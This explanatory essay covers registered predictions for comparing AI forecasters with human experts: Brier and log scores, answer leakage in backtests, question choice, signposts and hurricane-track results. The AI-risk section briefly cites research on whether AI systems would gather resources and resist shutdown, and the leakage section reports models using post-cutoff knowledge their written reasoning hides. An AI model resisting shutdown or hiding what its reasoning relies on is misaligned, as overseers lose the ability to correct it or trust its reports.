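# Registered predictions as a way to settle disagreements between AI and human experts

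## What a registered prediction is and how it is scored

A registered prediction is a forecast that someone records before anyone knows the outcome, together with a date, a rule for judging the outcome and a rule for scoring the forecast. Psychologists have used such records to test political experts, biologists to test methods of predicting protein shapes, and medical journals to keep investigators honest about clinical trials. Researchers now also use them to compare AI systems with human experts. The two often disagree, and an outcome that neither controls can show which was nearer the truth.

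Metaculus, a website that collects probability forecasts of future events, recorded one such disagreement in late 2024. The question was whether the chipmaker Nvidia would be the world's largest company by market value at the end of the year. Metaculus's Pro forecasters, a paid team with proven records, gave a median probability of 72%. The strongest bot in the tournament, an AI system that enters forecasts without human involvement, gave 3%.

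Anyone judging by the explanations would have sided with the Pros, who had Nvidia's value right, while the bot's comments put it at 1.2 trillion dollars, a third of the true figure. But Nvidia did not end the year on top, so the bot had the better forecast. Metaculus still thought that the Pros had done the better analysis and that the bot had been lucky. That may well be right, since even if 72% was the correct probability, the answer would be No 28% of the time. In the same tournament, the bot gave a 12% chance that Miami's lowest temperature in December would never fall below Anchorage's highest. The Pros gave it 86% and turned out to be right.

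Arguments cannot settle these disagreements, because a fluent case is easy to make. Harford (2026) remarks in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that experts and large language models (the text-trained systems behind chatbots) share a talent for plausible self-justification. To weigh their arguments on the merits, a reader would need the expertise in dispute. A reader can check outcomes without that expertise, though it takes many of them to tell skill from luck. The Pros' lead over the bots has since become so small that Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, could not distinguish it from chance.

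### The parts of a registered prediction

A complete registered prediction has a date stamp, an exact question, a resolution rule, a named resolver and a scoring rule. Each side makes its forecast without seeing the other's.

The date stamp prevents a forecaster from changing or misremembering a prediction after the outcome is known. It also shows what information each side could have had. According to Metaculus, the Pros in the spring 2026 tournament had three days to answer each question, and the bots answered during the last hour and a half of that window, so the bots had at most three days' more news than a Pro who answered early.

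The exact wording of a prediction matters more than it seems to. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 blog post, the writer asked two AI forecasting systems how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040, and they answered 7% and 8.8%. A human superforecaster, a person with an outstanding record in past tournaments, said 5 to 10%, depending on how one read the question. The "rate of colds" could mean the number of colds or the number of people who catch one in a given year. The superforecaster's answer varied by 5 percentage points depending on the reading, while the two AI answers differed by only 1.8, so a comparison on that wording would have measured how each side read the question.

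A resolution rule specifies the threshold and the source used to judge a prediction. Without one, the loser can claim afterwards to have meant something else. The cold question would have been hard to resolve even with perfect wording because, as one of the AI systems pointed out, the United States has no routine count of colds. By contrast, a Metaculus question about the average US petrol price in April 2026 resolved at $4.103 a gallon from official energy statistics. But precise criteria can depart from the common-sense meaning of a question, and Astral Codex Ten complains that traders on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, exploit this. A forecaster can then do well by predicting what the small print will count rather than the outcome people care about.

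No rule covers every case, so a neutral person has to apply the rules and have the power to annul questions. In spring 2026 Metaculus annulled 30 of its 327 questions, including one of the 100 it had put to the Pros. If either side could choose which tenth of the questions to drop, it could probably reverse any close result.

The same tournament shows why the scoring rule must be chosen before the results are known. The Pros beat the bots on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, and the average scores were almost equal. Someone who chose the rule afterwards could report a clear human lead by counting wins, or near-parity by comparing averages. Metaculus (2024) published its method for the series while questions in the first tournament were still open. It also had to choose in advance which bots would represent the AI side. The bots that score best out of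 173 on any set of questions will owe part of their success to luck, so Metaculus picked its team of ten using questions that the Pros did not answer.

Hiding the forecasts prevents copying. An AI that can see the experts' numbers can return them with small changes, and then no number of questions will show which side forecasts better. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites a figure from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a forecasting benchmark: forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Good Judgment sells the forecasts of human superforecasters, so it has an interest in making this point, but the figure is hard to explain unless the model relied heavily on the prices.

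Hiding the experts' entries during the test may not be enough, because a model could find other people's forecasts in its training data or through a search engine. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) note in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that people had been betting since May 2023, and giving their reasons, on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. To reduce this risk, Metaculus tries to avoid questions that closely match one on another site.

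### Where the practice comes from

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting checkable predictions from political and economic experts in the 1980s, after noticing that highly respected analysts of the cold war disagreed about almost everything. He waited for the outcomes and reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that the specialists had done barely better than chance. In later work he identified a small group of people who forecast much better, and he coined the word "superforecaster" for them.

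Biologists developed a similar design separately. Every two years since 1994, the organisers of the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) have given research groups the sequences of proteins whose three-dimensional structures are not yet public, so the groups cannot tune their methods to the answers. The groups submit their predicted structures, and independent assessors compare them with the structures found in laboratories.

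In medicine, registration was meant to prevent selective reporting. A trial measures many things, and a sponsor who has seen the data can promote whichever measure came out well. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its member journals would publish new trials only if the researchers had registered them publicly before enrolling the first patient. A trial's registered outcome serves the same purpose as a forecast's resolution rule and scoring rule.

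### The Brier score and the log score

Write p for the stated probability that an event will happen, and y for the outcome, 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950, is

(p − y)²

averaged over all the questions. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

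ln p if the event happens, ln(1 − p) if it does not.

The score is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. In this example, one side says 70% and the other 30%, and the table adds a forecast of 99% for contrast.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not happen | Log, event happens | Log, event does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | −1.20 | −0.36 |
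| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |

The two scores differ mainly in how they treat confident mistakes. Under the Brier score, the worst possible result on a question is 1, so raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% for something that does not happen increases the penalty by only about 0.02. Under the log score, the same change increases it by 2.3, and a forecast of 100% that fails receives an infinite penalty. Metaculus uses a log-based score and rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the question's range, partly to avoid extremely bad scores.

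When two sides forecast the same event, the difference between their log scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability one side gave to what happened divided by the probability the other side gave to it. For the 70% and 30% forecasts, if the event happens, the ratio is about 2.3 and the difference is 0.85. Metaculus multiplies this difference by 100 and calls the result a head-to-head score. On the Nvidia question, the bot had given 97% to No and the Pros 28%, a ratio of about 3.5, so the head-to-head score was 124 in the bot's favour.

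Both scores are proper, which means that a forecaster can expect to do best only by stating their true probability. Say that a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p. By their own lights, the scores they should expect are:

Brier: q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p = q.

If a forecaster believes an event has probability q but reports p, their expected log score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). The slope of this score with respect to p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only when p = q, where the expected score is highest.

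Some scores that look sensible fail this test. One is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, without squaring. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects an error of 0.42 from saying 70% but only 0.30 from saying 100%, so this score rewards exaggeration.

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters have reason to report their true probabilities only if they want the best average score. If the prize is for first place, they may do better by exaggerating. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster in 2023 who faces many questions about American politics in 2025 and thinks the presidential election is a coin toss. Honest answers would hedge on every question. Answering as if one candidate were certain to win gives a terrible score half the time and an outstanding one the other half, which makes first place much more likely. It is therefore safer to agree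 in advance to compare average scores than to use a leaderboard.

### Prospective tests and backtests

All this assumes that the test is prospective, meaning that forecasts are submitted before the outcome occurs. Epoch AI, a research organisation, points out that training data cannot contaminate ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, because nobody yet knows the answers to its questions. However, the answers can take months or years to arrive, and by then the model being tested may be obsolete. Many researchers therefore use a backtest, in which they ask about events that have already happened and try to withhold all later information.

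Keeping the answer from human forecasters is hard, and keeping it from language models may be harder. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways the answer can leak. The model's training data may include reports of the event, and a model that can search may look the event up.

Telling a model to forget what it learned in training does not fully stop it from using that knowledge. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 questions and told them to use only what anyone could have known before January 2023. Some of the questions had resolved before any model's training data ended, and the others resolved after every model's training data ended. If the instruction had worked, the models would have scored about equally well on both, but it removed only 48% of the gap in scores between the two sets.

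The later questions may have been harder. To check, Li and colleagues used questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell within DeepSeek-V3.2's training period but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek did better, with a Brier score of 0.136 against GPT-5.1's 0.204, although GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions new to both models. The scores showed that the models were drawing on later events, but in about 98% of cases their written reasoning did not mention those events. This is another reason not to settle disagreements by reading explanations.

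Search results can reveal a question's answer even when they are filtered by date. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran searches for 393 old Metaculus questions with Google's date filter set to the day each question opened. For 41% of the questions, at least one page gave the answer outright. One was a 2016 article whose list of related stories mentioned a North Korean missile launch of December 2023. They then took 93 questions with such a page and had a model forecast each one twice. Its Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages, hardly better than answering 50% every time, and 0.108 with pages that leaked strongly. Since they chose questions whose answers had leaked, the effect on an average backtest would be smaller.

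Even a model that can't search and has no memory of an event can sometimes deduce the outcome because it knows the question has already been resolved. For example, in 2021 it was reasonable to ask whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that is given this question in a 2025 backtest, and knows the year, can deduce that the answer is No, because the question already has an answer and she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known data set and at least 10% in another.

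A small leak distorts a forecast's score disproportionately. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) models leaked information as moving a forecast a fraction w of the way from its honest value to the true outcome. The error shrinks to (1 − w) of its original size, and the Brier score shrinks to (1 − w)² of its original value because it squares the error. When w = 0.5, the score improves by three quarters as much as it would if the forecaster knew the answer. For example, if the honest forecast for an event that happened was 30%, this leak raises it to 65%, and the Brier score falls from 0.49 to 0.12.

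Researchers commonly look for leakage by checking whether a model does better on events before its training cutoff than after it. Zhang and Stadie show that this check cannot work on its own. They scored five leading models only on questions that had resolved after their cutoffs, where no answer could have leaked, and four of the five still did significantly better on the older ones. Models legitimately have more information about the world near their cutoff than about the world a year later, which produces the same pattern in the scores as leakage.

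An outside reference helps to detect leakage, where a model has already seen the answers. A model's genuine knowledge should fade gradually for events after its training cutoff, whereas memorised answers stop there, so a sudden jump in error at that date suggests leakage. Another model that cannot have seen the answers can serve as a control. Using these methods, Zhang and Stadie found one clear sign of leakage among current models and no significant leakage at the cutoff in five others that the usual check would have flagged as suspicious. Such a null result can still miss a small leak. Ye and colleagues try to prevent leakage by replaying old prediction markets with a frozen copy of Reddit, in which the model can read only posts from before a chosen date.

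## Choosing questions on which the two sides disagree

Even a clean prospective test cannot separate two forecasters who give the same answers. Suppose an AI and a panel of experts both give a 90% chance that a bill will become law. Each gets a Brier score of 0.01 if it does and 0.81 if it does not. A hundred such questions would show whether the two are overconfident, since about 90 of the events should happen if the forecasts are well calibrated, but their scores would still be equal. A comparison needs discriminating questions, to which the two sides give clearly different probabilities.

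### How much evidence one outcome supplies

If the AI gives an event probability p and the experts give it q, the likelihood ratio in the AI's favour is p/q when the event happens and (1 − p)/(1 − q) when it does not. Someone judging which side has the right probability multiplies their starting odds by this ratio. For example, if they start at even odds, the AI says 70% and the experts say 30%, the odds become 7 to 3 in the AI's favour when the event happens. If both sides say 90%, the ratio is 1 whether or not the event happens, so the odds do not change.

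The two sides can work out in advance how much evidence a question should supply. If p is the right probability, the logarithm of the ratio will be ln(p/q) with probability p, and ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) the rest of the time. On average it will be

D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the lead in log score that the side with the right probability can expect on each question. It is zero when p and q are equal and positive otherwise.

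Likelihood ratios from separate questions multiply, so their logarithms add. Going from even odds to 20 to 1 takes a total of ln 20, or about 3.0. If one side says 70% and the other says 30%, and 70% is correct, each question adds an average of 0.7 × 0.847 − 0.3 × 0.847 = 0.339, so the total should reach 3.0 after about 9 questions. If the forecasts are 55% and 45%, and 55% is correct, the average is only 0.020, and the test needs about 150 questions.

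| The side that is right | The other side | Expected evidence per question | Questions to reach 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0 | no number is enough |
| 55% | 45% | 0.020 | about 150 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.037 | about 82 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.081 | about 37 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.339 | about 9 |
| 90% | 10% | 1.758 | about 2 |

Near the middle of the probability scale, the evidence from a question grows roughly with the square of the gap between the two sides' probabilities, so one question with a gap of 40 percentage points provides about as much evidence as 17 questions with a gap of 10. When both probabilities are close to zero, settling the disagreement can take thousands of questions.

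These are averages, so a test planned around them will often fall short. After 9 questions at 70% against 30%, the side that is right has only a 46% chance of having odds of at least 20 to 1 in its favor. After 22 questions, the chance is 91%. The arithmetic also assumes the questions are independent. Nine questions about the same election provide closer to one question's worth of evidence than nine, because a single surprise would decide most of them.

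When a question is about whether a number will exceed a threshold, the choice of threshold strongly affects how many questions the test needs. Suppose the AI expects a company's sales next quarter to be $110 million and the experts expect $100 million, each with a standard deviation of $10 million. If the threshold is $105 million, the AI should give a probability of 69% and the experts 31%, and the test needs about 10 such questions. If the threshold is $130 million, the probabilities are 2.3% and 0.1%, and the test needs about 70 questions even if the AI is right. Scoring each side's whole distribution, without a threshold, provides more evidence per question than either threshold does and reduces the number needed to 6.

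### When neither side is right

Usually neither side has exactly the right probability. If the true probability is r, the AI's is p and the experts' is q, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the AI and the experts gave to the outcome will average D(r, q) − D(r, p) per question, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Evidence will accumulate for the side with the smaller D, which may not be the side closer in percentage points. Suppose the true probability is 80%, the AI says 99% and the experts say 55%. The AI is off by 19 points and the experts by 25, so the AI would do better on the Brier score. Under the log score, the experts would be ahead by 20 to 1 after about 10 questions, because the AI is penalized so heavily each time the event doesn't happen. Which side is "less wrong" depends on how much an overconfident forecast would harm the people who will use it,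 and they should decide that when they choose the scoring rule.

The problem is worse when the two sides are equally wrong. Suppose one side gives 70% to every event on the list, the other gives 30%, and each event is really a coin toss. The expected evidence is zero, but the running total still rises and falls by chance. A side's ratio passes 20 to 1 once it is four questions ahead. One side always gets that far ahead eventually, and on average it takes only 16 tosses. Anyone who checks the score after every question and stops when it passes 20 to 1 will therefore always find a winner, even though the two forecasters are equally bad.

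Stopping early would do little harm if one side's probabilities were right, because the other side would have only about a 3% chance of ever getting four ahead. But nobody knows beforehand that one side is right. The two sides can protect themselves by fixing the number of questions in advance and by adding a third forecaster, the plain average of their two answers. Suppose the series stops at 10 to 6. The winner's ratio is 30 to 1 against the loser but only 1.3 to 1 against the average. The average was 50% on every question, so the winner did hardly better than a forecaster who knew nothing.

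### Judging the same cases

All of this assumes that the two sides answer the same questions. Otherwise, the side with the easier ones will look better. Mellers describes such a dispute in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*. It concerned the forecasting tournaments that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran in the 2010s. Forecasters could choose which questions to answer and when, and critics argued in 2024 that some had seemed more accurate than they were because they could pick easier questions.

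In a paired design, both sides judge every case, so the difficulty of the cases cancels out. The design also shows where the information lies. Suppose an AI and a panel of experts each answer yes or no to the same 200 questions, with these invented results:

| | Experts right | Experts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 150 | 24 |
| AI wrong | 10 | 16 |

The AI got 174 right and the experts 160. In 166 cases both were right or both were wrong, so those cases don't favour either side. The whole difference comes from the other 34 cases, of which the AI got 24 right and the experts 10. If the two were equally good, each of these cases would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 24 to 10 would come up about 2.4% of the time. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. The more common version computes (24 − 10)²/(24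 + 10) = 5.8 and compares it with a chi-squared distribution, which gives about 1.6%.

If the AI and the experts had scored the same 87% and 80% on two separate sets of 200 questions, a difference that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Pairing makes the same result more convincing without extra questions. But the test does not measure how much the difference matters. Its result would be the same if the two had agreed on 16,000 cases instead of 166, even though the AI's advantage would then be less than one case in a thousand.

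Yes-or-no answers also leave out how confident each forecaster is. Forecasts of 51% and 49% count as disagreement, while 51% and 99% count as agreement. If both sides give probabilities, it is better to compare their log scores on each question, so that larger gaps between their forecasts carry more weight.

### Signposts for a larger dispute

People often want to settle a bigger question than who forecasts better, one that will not resolve for decades. They therefore look for signposts, which are earlier events whose outcomes bear on that question. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dispute over whether climate change will kill or displace more than 2 billion people by 2100. The average global temperature in 2040 would be a useful signpost, although it would leave much of the dispute open.

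The Forecasting Research Institute, where McCaslin and colleagues did this work, has two measures of how good a signpost is. The value of information is the amount by which one person can expect the answer to change their view. Write U for the event in dispute, c for the signpost happening and P(U|c) for the person's probability of U if it does. Then

VOI = P(c) · D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) · D(P(U|not c), P(U)),

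where D is the same function as before. It is the improvement in log score on U that the person expects from learning how the signpost turned out. A big change of view contributes little if the person thinks it very unlikely to happen. The largest possible value is what they would gain from learning U itself, −P(U) ln P(U) − (1 − P(U)) ln(1 − P(U)), and the Institute usually reports a signpost's value as a percentage of that maximum.

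The value of discrimination concerns two people, and measures how much closer together they can expect to be once they know the answer. The Institute measures the disagreement between probabilities a and b as J(a, b) = D(a, b) + D(b, a). This is what the first person would gain in expected log score by switching to the second's view, if the second is right, plus the same the other way round. Then

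VOD = J(now) − [w · J(if c) + (1 − w) · J(if not c)].

The weight w is a compromise between the two sides' probabilities for the signpost, calculated by taking the geometric mean of their odds. The Institute calls a question a convergent crux if its value is positive, which means the two sides should end up closer together, and a divergent crux if its value is negative, which means they should end up further apart.

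*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the example of two people, Alice and Bob, who disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. The signpost is the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as capable as people at most mental work.

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | 99% | 1% |
| Catastrophe | 60% | 1% |
| Catastrophe, if AGI arrives | 60% | 60% |
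| Catastrophe, if it does not | 60% | 0.4% |

The signpost has no value of information for Alice, because her forecast would be 60% either way. For Bob, its value of information is 0.01 × 2.09 + 0.99 × 0.0024 = 0.023, a little over 40% of his maximum of 0.056.

Their disagreement now is J(60%, 1%) = 2.95. If AGI arrives, it falls to zero. If it does not, it rises to J(60%, 0.4%) = 3.53. Their odds on AGI are 99 to 1 and 1 to 99, which have a geometric mean of 1 to 1, so w is one half and the expected disagreement afterwards is 1.77. The value of discrimination is about 1.2, or 40% of what they started with. (The Institute's own figure is 0.52, which is the same quantity in base-10 logarithms.)

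The compromise weight produces an average of 40% that neither Alice nor Bob believes. Alice is almost certain that the signpost will end the argument, while Bob is almost certain that it will slightly widen the gap, so the figure shouldn't be read as a forecast that they will converge. Rosenberg and colleagues also calculate how much one side would learn if the other side's probability for the signpost were right. They see an opportunity for a bet when this differs greatly from what the first side expects to learn.

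Alice and Bob are also unusual in that their whole dispute depends on one question. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that when people disagree a lot, a single question is unlikely to bring them much closer, because if such a question existed, they would probably disagree less already. They would need several signposts, whose values can't simply be added together because the events may be correlated. When the Institute tried its measures on AI risk, the best near-term signpost was expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap.

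Two sides can give very different forecasts on a question that has little bearing on their main disagreement. For example, two people who disagree about climate change might answer a question about next month's petrol price with probabilities of 99% and 1%. The result would be strong evidence about which of them forecasts petrol prices better, but it would not change either person's view on climate change. The two sides should choose a question about an event if they disagree about whether it will happen but agree on what it would mean for their dispute.

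### How the choice of questions goes wrong

The simplest danger is that one side picks the questions and favours its own view, perhaps without meaning to. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won the Nobel prize in economics, describes this bias in *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture on joint research by scientists who disagree. He says that theorists use their intuition to pick experiments likely to support their own theory, and do not fully realise how far this favours it. In a joint project, the opponent pushes for experiments that might embarrass the theorist. Kahneman took part in three such experimental projects, and in every one both sides made predictions that failed.

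The sides can nominate equal numbers of questions, or let a third party write them. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, examined whether language models could propose tests for scientists who disagree. If one side is an AI, the model that proposes the questions should at least be a different one.

Choosing the questions with the largest gaps between forecasts is risky because some of those gaps will come from misreading the question or from a factual mistake, like the bot's figure for Nvidia's value. A factual mistake should count as part of a forecaster's performance, but a misreading should not. A neutral person can catch many misreadings by asking each side to restate the question in its own words before the forecasts become final.

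Vague wording is harder to fix, because a precise question can fail to capture the original idea. McCaslin and colleagues started from ideas such as "major progress in interpretability by 2030" (interpretability is the study of what goes on inside AI systems), which no one could resolve. Their question writers drafted several questions for each idea. They thought up cases in which a question would resolve Yes although the idea had not come true, or No although it had. They also changed thresholds that made one answer nearly certain.

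A precise question can still test only a side claim. Participants in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues broadly agreed that it mattered whether AI systems with very different goals would all tend to gather resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers asked whether there would be at least four peer-reviewed examples of this by 2030. The typical participant on each side said the answer would not change their view of the risk at all. One participant thought such examples would be easy to produce, and another said the forecast depended entirely on who judged them.

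People may also picture different events behind the same answer. Rosenberg and colleagues discuss the question "Will an AI resist being shut down?" Someone who thinks AI is dangerous will imagine a system defying a government, while someone who doesn't will imagine a trivial case that meets the criteria on a technicality. Both can then take a Yes as confirming their view. Or people may agree on the event but draw opposite conclusions from it. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Conditional Trees* objected that an early AI disaster might be a sign of greater danger, but might also reduce the danger by frightening governments into acting. Both problems are manageable if each side writes down, before the outcome is known, how much it would change its view and in which direction.

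The choice of judge can also make a question less useful. One question in the Rosenberg study was whether a panel chosen by the more worried side would decide that, by 2030, there was a solution in principle to the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Both sides gave a Yes a 5% chance. The worried participants said that a Yes would cut their estimate of the risk from 25% to 2%, while the typical sceptic's estimate would not have changed.

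### A protocol both sides could sign

Agreeing on all this takes time. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 joint projects between scientific opponents. Most found the work harder than an ordinary project, often because of long discussions about methods and definitions, though serious personal conflict was rare. All 29 came from projects that were published or close to publication, so the survey may well understate the difficulty.

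The protocol below would fit on a page. The numbers are suggestions, but the two sides should fix them before anyone makes a forecast.

1. The AI side names the model version, the prompt and the search tools. The expert side names its members and its method of combining their answers. Neither side changes these during the test.
2. Each side nominates 30 questions on the agreed subject. A neutral registrar writes the final wording, closing date, source and threshold for each, and asks each side to restate the question in its own words.
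3. Both sides send sealed forecasts between 1% and 99%. The registrar keeps equal numbers from each side's nominations, starting with the largest gaps, until the expected evidence adds up to 10, using whichever of D(p, q) and D(q, p) is smaller. At 70% against 30%, that takes 30 questions. If the total falls short, both sides nominate more.
4. Each side lists the assumptions behind its forecasts, with the probability that each will hold and the forecast it would make if it did not.
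5. A resolver who has not seen the forecasts decides the outcomes and may annul a question, giving reasons in writing.
6. The registrar computes the log scores once, after the last question resolves, and publishes everything.
7. If the questions are signposts, each side also records its probability for the larger claim now, its probability after a Yes and its probability after a No.
8. Either side may propose one further round, on the same terms. The first result stands whatever the second one is.

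| Result | What both sides agree to conclude |
|---|---|
| Ratio of 20 or more for the AI, which also outscores the average of the two | The AI forecasts questions of this kind better. The experts will start from its number and give a reason when they depart from it. |
| Ratio of 20 or more for the experts, who also outscore the average | The experts forecast questions of this kind better. The AI's developers will not offer it as a replacement for them here. |
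| Ratio of 20 or more for one side, but the average scores at least as well | One side beat the other, but users should rely on the average. |
| Ratio below 20 either way | The test did not separate the two sides, and neither claims a win. |

People will be most tempted to break the agreement in the last row, because a side that leads by 5 to 1 will want to say that it won. That agreement is worth more if both sides have signed it in public. The Templeton World Charity Foundation (2024), which funds tests between rival theories of consciousness, describes the same practice in those tests, where all sides have to register their hypotheses publicly beforehand.

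### Duhem's objection

The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment can never test a hypothesis in isolation. A prediction follows from the hypothesis together with many other assumptions, for example about the instruments or the conditions. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one assumption must be false, but we can't tell which from the failure alone, so the losing side can always keep its hypothesis and blame an assumption.

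Kahneman describes explaining away unwelcome results himself. About 40 years before his lecture, he and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, disagreed about the role of attention in a visual effect. He designed experiments, and she agreed that the results he expected would contradict her theory. He got those results, but each time she found a plausible way within minutes to reconcile them with her theory. When she designed a test of his theory and the result went against him, he did the same. He thinks they were both sincere. Before an experiment, it is hard to see what extra assumption would reconcile a theory with an unwelcome result, and people lazily concede that there is none. Once they know the result, they can work backwards from it to find one.

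The objection has less force when the question is only who forecasts better. A forecaster who says 90% has already allowed for everything that might go wrong, including false assumptions, so the score covers those assumptions too. If an AI developer blames a loss on a broken search tool, the loss still counts, because anyone who relied on the forecast also relied on the tool. The objection matters much more for signposts, where the two sides want to infer something about a theory from a failed prediction.

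One reply is to register the assumptions too. Suppose experts predict that a drug trial will succeed. They give 95% if it enrols as many patients as planned and 50% if it does not, with a 90% chance that it will. Their overall forecast is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 90.5%. If the trial fails, there is a 53% chance, by their own numbers, that enrolment fell short, so it is reasonable for them to suggest that as an explanation. But anyone can now check the enrolment, and if it was as planned, they can no longer blame it for the failure.

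If enrolment did fall short, the experts' excuse is valid, but they still score badly. They had given poor enrolment a 10% chance and failure in that case a 50% chance, for a total log score of ln 0.1 + ln 0.5 = −3.0. If enrolment had gone to plan and the drug had failed anyway, they would have scored ln 0.9 + ln 0.05 = −3.1. Misjudging enrolment therefore hurts their score almost as much as misjudging the drug would have.

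Nobody can list every assumption in advance, and for the reason Kahneman gave, the list may omit the important one. Under the rules he later worked out with his opponents, both sides therefore accept beforehand that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may propose another experiment afterwards. A side that explains away the first result can then turn its explanation into a new prediction. Astronomers did much the same in the nineteenth century. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, blamed an unknown planet and calculated where it should be. Observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position in 1846. Le Verrier later attributed an anomaly in Mercury's orbit to another unseen planet, Vulcan. Astronomers searched for Vulcan for decades without success, and in 1915 Einstein explained the anomaly with a new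 theory of gravity.

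## Hurricane tracks, where AI and official forecasts are checked within days

Hurricane forecasters find out within five days whether they were right. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecasts the path and strength of every tropical cyclone (the general name for hurricanes and their weaker forms) in the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific. Since 2025 an AI model from Google DeepMind has forecast the same storms.

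### How the NHC keeps score

The NHC starts a new forecast for each storm every six hours and publishes it three hours later. The forecast gives the position of the storm's centre and its highest sustained wind at eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. A database called the Automated Tropical Cyclone Forecast system stores it with the computer models' forecasts. After the storm, NHC staff reconstruct the path it took, called the best track. A forecast's track error is the shortest distance over the Earth's surface between the storm's predicted position and its position on the best track at the same time.

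*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) sets out these rules and the results for 2025. The procedure has almost every part of a registered prediction, but it lacks a neutral resolver because the NHC draws the best track and also competes. Outsiders can recompute the errors from the archive, and several do, which limits the harm. The best track is also a smoothed line, which can lie 5 to 10 miles from the storm's actual centre. Errors at 12 hours average about 20 nautical miles (23 miles), so a one-mile lead is weak evidence of greater accuracy.

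Scoring also needs a rule for timing, because the main American weather model, the GFS, takes about four hours to run. A run on noon data finishes an hour after the NHC publishes its noon forecast, so the NHC scores an earlier run, with its track shifted to pass through the storm's current position. DeepMind's entry, GDMI, is an average of many runs adjusted the same way, so it starts from data at least six hours older than the forecasters have.

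Some seasons are easier than others, so the NHC also compares each forecast with a simple baseline called CLIPER5. This uses only the storm's recent behaviour and the habits of past storms, with no information about the current atmosphere. Skill is the percentage by which a forecast beats it:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error.

### The 2025 season

Google DeepMind introduced its hurricane model in June 2025 and, according to WPLG Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025), trained it on global weather data and 45 years of cyclone records. The model predicts from patterns in that data, which takes far less computing than solving the physical equations of the atmosphere on supercomputers, as conventional models do.

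The NHC made 240 Atlantic forecasts that year, well below the usual 325 or so. Their average error rose from 20 nautical miles at 12 hours ahead to 162 at 120 hours ahead, and was below the previous five-year average at every lead time. The comparison with DeepMind covers fewer forecasts because it includes only those for which every model was available. The errors below are in nautical miles.

| Hours ahead | Atlantic: NHC | Atlantic: DeepMind | Forecasts | Eastern Pacific: NHC | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind | Forecasts |
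|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 193 | 18.0 | 18.3 | 180 |
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 170 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 157 |
| 36 | 41.9 | 34.8 | 155 | 35.2 | 34.5 | 135 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 135 | 41.1 | 38.7 | 116 |
| 60 | 62.2 | 50.8 | 117 | 46.7 | 42.0 | 99 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 103 | 52.6 | 45.3 | 87 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 78 | 77.8 | 56.7 | 66 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 59 | 111.9 | 87.3 | 49 |

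In the Atlantic, DeepMind's track forecasts were more accurate than the NHC's from 12 to 72 hours ahead. The two were nearly equal at 96 hours, and the NHC was slightly more accurate at 120. In the eastern Pacific, they were similarly accurate up to 36 hours. DeepMind was more accurate from 48 hours onwards, by more than a fifth at 96 and 120 hours.

Cangialosi and colleagues call DeepMind's lead over the NHC in the Atlantic slight, although its error at 72 hours was 18% smaller. Their chart shows skill, the percentage by which a forecast's error is smaller than the baseline's. The NHC scored 72% and DeepMind 77%, and the gap looks small because both errors were far below the baseline's 294 nautical miles.

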